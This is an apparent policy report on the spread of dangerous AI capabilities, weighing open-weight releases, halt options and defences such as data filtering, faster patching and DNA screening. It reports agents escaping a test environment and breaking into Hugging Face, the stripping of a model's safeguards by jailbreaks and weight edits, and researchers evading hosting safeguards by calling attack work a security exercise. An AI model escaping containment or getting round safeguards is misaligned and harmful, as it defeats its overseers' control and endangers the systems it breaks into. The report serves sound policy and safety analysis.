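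### An early test of the buffer

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured. AISI warned that it could not use its figures on how far open models lag behind to predict how soon they would match these two.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level "by all measures" in less than half a year. GLM-5.3's developer had published the weights by about mid-September. Barry's estimate casts some doubt on Lambert's claim, because a lag of six to seven months behind closed models would put GLM-5.3 level with those of February or March.

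Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. A flood of announcements of critical software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". Cyberattack responders were under strain, and reports of hacks increased. At the end of October, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might have been the wrong word.

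The episode is hard to interpret because an announced flaw is often one that defenders have found and are fixing, so a surge in announcements can mean that the buffer is working. Lambert doesn't show how many of the flaws were found with open models, or how many of the hacks depended on those models. He also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A real attacker would still have had to get victims to visit the site, so he thinks finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm.

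Models have improved again since then. In December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-protected simulated network in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. A typical successful run by the newer Astra model cost $168. Help Net Security cautions that no security staff were watching the network, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

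OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model with similar abilities would arrive between January and April 2027. Defenders would then have faced two large jumps in about a year.

### When a head start is not enough

Like a compute threshold, monitoring large clusters works better for tracking the most advanced models than for stopping the spread of a particular ability, such as engineering smallpox. Toner compares controlling such an ability to nuclear controls in a world where bombs need less and less uranium. In that world, inspectors would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

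A better model also doesn't always protect people from a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a toxic agent. A much more capable model may still fail to find a cure, because designing a poison and treating its victims are different problems. Some defences would be possible but intrusive. An AI system that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages, and one that protects a company's network might need permission to act without human approval.

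Progress could also be too fast for any of this to work. Toner accepts that several threats could arrive at once, or that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. In the second case, defenders would have no buffer.

Some researchers also fear that advanced AI systems could pursue their own goals and escape human control. A company that finds it can't control its new model can choose not to use it, but as training becomes cheaper, somebody less careful may eventually build a similar one. The careful company can't safely use its own model as a defence, and its lead shrinks if it slows down to work on safety. Toner doesn't claim that adaptation would solve this problem. Heim and Pilz say that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should prepare ways to delay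 the spread of capabilities that defenders can't handle.

### Barnett's case for keeping the option to stop

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett considers the most drastic form of delay, a halt to frontier AI development. He asks whether governments could still impose one if they later decided that development was too dangerous, and what might make a halt impossible.

His plan follows the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would limit training, unmonitored clusters and research. Countries would also track new chips from the factory onward and check each other's compliance. He notes that governments would need much the same system to slow development or require particular safety methods, so it would be useful even if they never ordered a halt.

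The plan focuses on training, on the view that a dangerous model would be extremely hard to contain once it existed. Training creates many copies of the weights on different chips, and developers save more along the way, so no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The plan also defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a model that does, or be modified to do either.

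Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to stop, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Rating | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving |
| | New approaches, or longer reasoning by finished models, make training limits ineffective |
| | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model |
| | Someone releases such a model, or a thief takes the weights |
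| | Someone releases AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips |
| | Chip production spreads to too many places to track |
| | Developers learn to train models across many small sites |
| | Restrictions on research fail |
| | Society comes to depend on AI, or the public supports further development |
| | War or a shift in power makes agreement harder |
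| Reversible | Operators find ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| | AI companies gain political influence |
| | Countries refuse inspections |
| | Nobody is willing to enforce the rules |

Most of the problems rated worst involve new knowledge or models that people can copy. The reversible problems are mainly political, and he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The problems also make each other worse. For example, better algorithms let smaller clusters train dangerous models, so every untracked chip matters more.

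Barnett gives no date by which the option will disappear. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, so Barnett wants them to act before the evidence is clear.

He recommends five things that governments could start now:

- find out where AI chips are, and require new ones to prove their location in order to work
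- keep chip manufacturing concentrated, partly by restricting exports of the machines that make chips
- pay for research into chip monitoring that can withstand attacks by a government
- require developers to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers
- begin exchanging information between the United States and China, for example about the location of large data centres

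### Acting early or adapting

Barnett says these steps would cost relatively little, but he doesn't estimate any of the costs. Reporting rules, research funding and diplomacy are fairly cheap. A chip that stops working when it can't prove its location is riskier, because a fault could shut down a hospital's servers. His proposal to limit small buyers' direct purchases would leave universities and new companies dependent on a few cloud providers.

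None of the five steps slows algorithmic progress, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. They would keep the option of a halt open only while training a dangerous model takes a cluster large enough to notice. The steps will achieve less each year, which is a good reason to take them soon. Governments could also pay for the whole system and still lose the option. Restrictions on research might prevent that, but he proposes them only as part of the halt itself.

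In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for adaptation instead. They think controls on access to AI are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. They also expect demands for control to spread from chips to open-weight models and then to the movement of researchers.

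They compare AI with earlier tools that find software flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone could download them. Security worsened for a while, and teenagers took down major websites, but defenders used the same tools to make software safer. This is encouraging evidence about hacking, where defenders can often fix a flaw by sending out an update, but weaker evidence about biology, where human vulnerabilities can't be fixed that way.

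Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can delay widespread access by only a few months, which agrees with the measured lag. They admit that governments have done little to prepare, because the work requires many agencies, new laws and money. This also weakens their own case, because agencies that made little progress over several years are unlikely to finish in six months. A short delay helps only if people use it to adapt, though they may be unable to adapt without it.

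Controlling AI and adapting to its spread are compatible. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) present adaptation as a complement to controls on developing and spreading AI. They expect those controls to become less feasible as the number of developers grows. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of new capabilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about. Early reports on what new models can do would help defenders decide what to prepare for, and would also help with Barnett's question of when to stop.

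The underlying disagreement is about which danger matters most. If it is misuse by criminals and terrorists, permanent restrictions would sacrifice a great deal of freedom for a delay of a few months, and the money would be better spent on defences. If it is an AI system that nobody can control, defences such as better passwords and vaccine factories would not be enough, and the ability to stop training could be worth large sacrifices. Nobody has shown that such a system is close, but Barnett argues that governments can't safely wait for proof. His argument justifies the steps on his list that require little sacrifice more easily than those that require a lot, because uncertainty about when a danger will arrive doesn't show how much to give up to prevent it.

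## What can limit harm once a capable model can be downloaded?

Once a capable model is on someone's laptop, nobody else can see or stop what it does there. But to cause serious harm, its owner usually has to reach other people or their computers. A fraudster needs somebody to send money, and a hacker needs a way into somebody else's computer. Defences at those points work no matter which model the attacker used. Developers can also keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model before they publish it, and this has survived tampering better than safeguards added afterwards. Neither measure prevents all harm, so the decision to publish still matters a great deal.

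### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are ordinary computer files, so downloaded copies keep working after the developer deletes the weights from its own site, and anyone who has a copy can post it again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that nobody can withdraw all the copies of a published model. Sharing weights with only a limited group is also risky. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

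Chip controls don't cover a downloaded model running on a laptop, because the laptop needs no data centre, restricted chip or internet connection. The remaining measures depend on other organisations.

| Measure | Who acts | Effect on someone offline with a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, delaying or withholding a release | Developers, sometimes with government testers | Can keep the model from them, but does nothing once they have it |
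| Protecting weights from theft | Developers | Same |
| Detecting distillation | Companies that sell access to models | May keep an ability out of future open models |
| Filtering training data | Developers | Lasts, but the user can supply missing information |
| Training a model to refuse | Developers | The user can remove it cheaply |
| Removing files, checking customers, monitoring use | Hosting sites and cloud companies | Almost none |
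| Patching software, screening DNA orders, checking payments | Software makers and users, DNA suppliers, banks | Still works |

### Testing and delaying a release

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

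Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them than the company intended. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of building attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more training, so even an update to an existing model needs its own tests. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another company with enough compute could have tried something similar.

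Government tests can come too late to influence a release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published it. By then the weights were public, but the results could still be used to warn defenders.

Tests of an open-weight model also have to measure what it can do without its safeguards, because users can remove them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the study, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the result is consistent with the cheap removal of Llama 2's safety training. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3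 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

Anthropic, by contrast, had kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and, from April, given access only to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

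This is good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws. It is weaker evidence that the delay prevented attacks, because nobody knows how many of those flaws criminals would have found. The advantage was also brief. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's 56. Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders even less time, and many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a single update.

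### Theft and distillation

A developer that withholds a model has to keep thieves from taking the weights. It can encrypt them, give few employees access to them, and limit how much data can leave the servers that hold them. Limiting outgoing data works best for very large models, so capable models become easier to steal as they shrink. At 16 bits per parameter, a model the size of GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, takes up about 1.5 TB. If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, a thief needs two weeks to copy it. At the same limit, a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model would take three hours.

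Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies protect their model weights, because a company may not announce a theft or even notice it. The intruder may also be an AI system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing the model itself. A company that sells access to its model can try to detect this by looking for suspicious accounts, unusual request volumes and repetitive questions. A summary on longform.social says that Anthropic's automated filters look for attempts to extract a model's capabilities as well as for dangerous requests, but the summary gives no success rate.

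Large campaigns are easier to detect than small ones. The day-long laptop fine-tuning job described earlier used ten million tokens. Collecting that many through 1,000 accounts would take only 10,000 tokens from each, half the length of one long reasoning answer. Detection is therefore more likely to stop a company copying a broad range of abilities than someone who wants a narrow skill. It can't stop anyone from using an open-weight model as the teacher.

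### Filtering what a model learns

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing a subject from a model's training text keeps the model from learning about it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop, on 550 billion tokens. Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the main collection. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In a milder one, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

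The researchers measured the result with questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Many of the original multiple-choice questions were too easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among four options. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder test, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall.

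The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with other safeguards, which usually fail within several hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, as an innocent user might. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

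That fine-tuning attack takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or roughly a week on the fast laptop. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a few hundred training steps can probably run thousands more, but they think good training text may be harder to get. The question set and documents they used cost their creators over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

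The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. A laptop owner could fine-tune the model and supply passages offline. O'Brien and colleagues point out, in discussing search tools, that someone who already has the right passage may gain less from the model. But the model could still help a novice understand the passage.

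Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, while other studies have found that it doesn't reliably prevent general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. GLM-5.3 also improved through practice on realistic tasks.

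The experiment also used models weaker than other open models of their size, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a person could make a weapon. Several large developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that disclosed exactly what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Filtering also can't change the unfiltered models that people already have.

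### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A hosting site can refuse to carry a model or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. Either measure may deter casual misuse, and requiring identification also gives investigators a list of names. Both have little effect on determined users once copies exist elsewhere.

Cloud companies have more control, because the largest open models need servers that most people don't own. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model after training. It finds that 15 already have a working commercial basis at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

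These companies can identify the account behind a request and count the tokens it uses. They can also block some answers, restrict which tools an agent may use and shut down a customer's access. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, though approved customers can opt out of having their content stored.

Proving any of this to an outsider is harder. A secure area of a chip could certify which model produced an answer, but none of the companies offers this through its ordinary model service. A mathematical proof that reveals neither the model nor the question still needs years of research. *Beyond Training* also found no company that reports the energy used for each answer.

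A measure with a commercial basis may not stop a determined attacker. *Beyond Training* rates each measure against 12 kinds of adversary, who differ in their resources and in whether they build, adapt, host or only use the model. It rates filtering a model's answers as adequate against two of the 12, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. It rates no measure as adequate against a government that runs the servers itself. These ratings are one author's judgements, though a second person rated seven of the measures and agreed on five.

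*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in an October 2026 experiment, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on a web browser without triggering a safeguard at any company that hosted the model, including Z.ai. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked like those of a real attacker.

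Closer monitoring might catch more attackers, but companies would have to read more of their customers' questions. That is more intrusive than monitoring a training run, because people ask models about their health, work and families.

*Beyond Training* treats local use on consumer hardware as a gap in its coverage. Someone who runs a model on their own laptop has no account to suspend and sends no requests to log. A cloud company's customer checks still apply to anyone who runs a fine-tuned model on its servers.

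### Patching software faster

When programmers fix a security flaw in open-source software, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Anyone who compares the old and new code can learn where the flaw was. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The change in the code is still visible during that time.

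Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available at the time. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early experiments, so a beginner might not have been able to repeat the work for $1,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of compute, though the researchers think better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

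GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, which is too large for a laptop. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters and takes up about 160 GB at 4 bits. With the heavier compression used to fit DeepSeek V4 Flash on a MacBook, it would take up about 91 GB, which would fit. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 Flash built an attack on Chrome from two publicly known flaws in eight hours for $20.40. That doesn't show that a heavily compressed copy on a laptop could do the same.

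A laptop would also be slow. At Z.ai's price for GLM-5.3's output, $1,000 buys at most 230 million tokens, which a laptop would take about ten weeks to generate at 37 tokens a second. Much of the money probably went on text the model read, which a laptop processes faster. Still, Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, so an attacker with one slow machine might finish after most users have the fix.

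Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Software makers can speed up the release of a fix, but their customers still have to install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. Companies often test an update before installing it in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require them to shut something down.

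Attackers can already move faster than that. They exploited one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another in under ten hours, according to Digital Today, which cites a 2026 report from Google. Defenders also have more fixes to install because AI models are finding so many flaws. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* links the rise in reports to programmes such as Glasswing.

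After its work with Mythos Preview, Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively. Epoch AI's attacks succeeded months after Mozilla's large round of fixes in April, which shows that finding flaws first is not enough if the fixes reach users slowly. Mozilla could still be right, since the remaining flaws may be fewer and harder to find.

### DNA orders and payments

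Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. This screening works equally well whether the buyer got advice from a laptop model, a hosted model or a textbook.

Screening DNA orders doesn't cover every way to get synthetic DNA. A buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and laboratories with their own synthesis machines may not need a supplier. In published tests, researchers have also got disguised orders past some companies. Screening does nothing about dangerous organisms that someone can obtain without ordering DNA. The number of attackers it deters is hard to measure because such attacks are so rare. The case for it rests mainly on how little it burdens honest customers and how severe the attacks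 it might prevent would be.

Fraud controls work similarly. A bank can delay an unusual transfer or check that the account belongs to the person the customer means to pay. A company can require an employee to phone a known number before changing a supplier's bank details. These checks don't depend on recognising text written by AI, so better writing alone won't defeat them.

Such checks could save a lot of money. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, though that figure doesn't show how much of the fraud involved AI or how much the checks would prevent. The checks also slow down honest payments, and they offer little protection against the disinformation and faked sexual images that Puri simulated, because publishing the material can itself do the harm.

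### The dispute over open weights

Open weights help defenders too. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few companies controlling them. A small software project without access to Glasswing can use GLM-5.3 to check its own code. Fasano and colleagues criticise the model's release but accept that its abilities can help defenders.

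Researchers also need weights for many safety experiments. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study how filtering changes them internally. Doctors and lawyers can also use a downloaded model on confidential records without sending them to an outside company.

Competition lowers prices as well. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34 per task.

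Those who favour limits point out that the developer of a closed model can correct a mistake after release by changing the safeguards or closing accounts, but the developer of an open model can't. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it benefits if governments agree with him, while Z.ai benefits if they disagree.

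The evidence on hacking is mixed. In the American and British tests of Kimi K3, the best closed models with their safeguards off reached the most serious level of attack in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it in none. But GLM-5.3 was considerably stronger a few weeks later.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an acknowledgement that governments can no longer reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users. This is a reasonable argument against withholding a model that is no more dangerous than those already available. But withholding makes the most difference for the first model with a new dangerous ability, and the argument is a poor reason to publish that one.

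The argument for openness is also stronger for software, where defenders can send out a fix, than for biology. A developer could therefore publish a model that is good at programming but filter the most dangerous biology from its training text. Biologists doing legitimate work would lose some of the model's help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies hosting a filtered model could restore that help by giving the model access to the missing information only when it is working for a trusted user.
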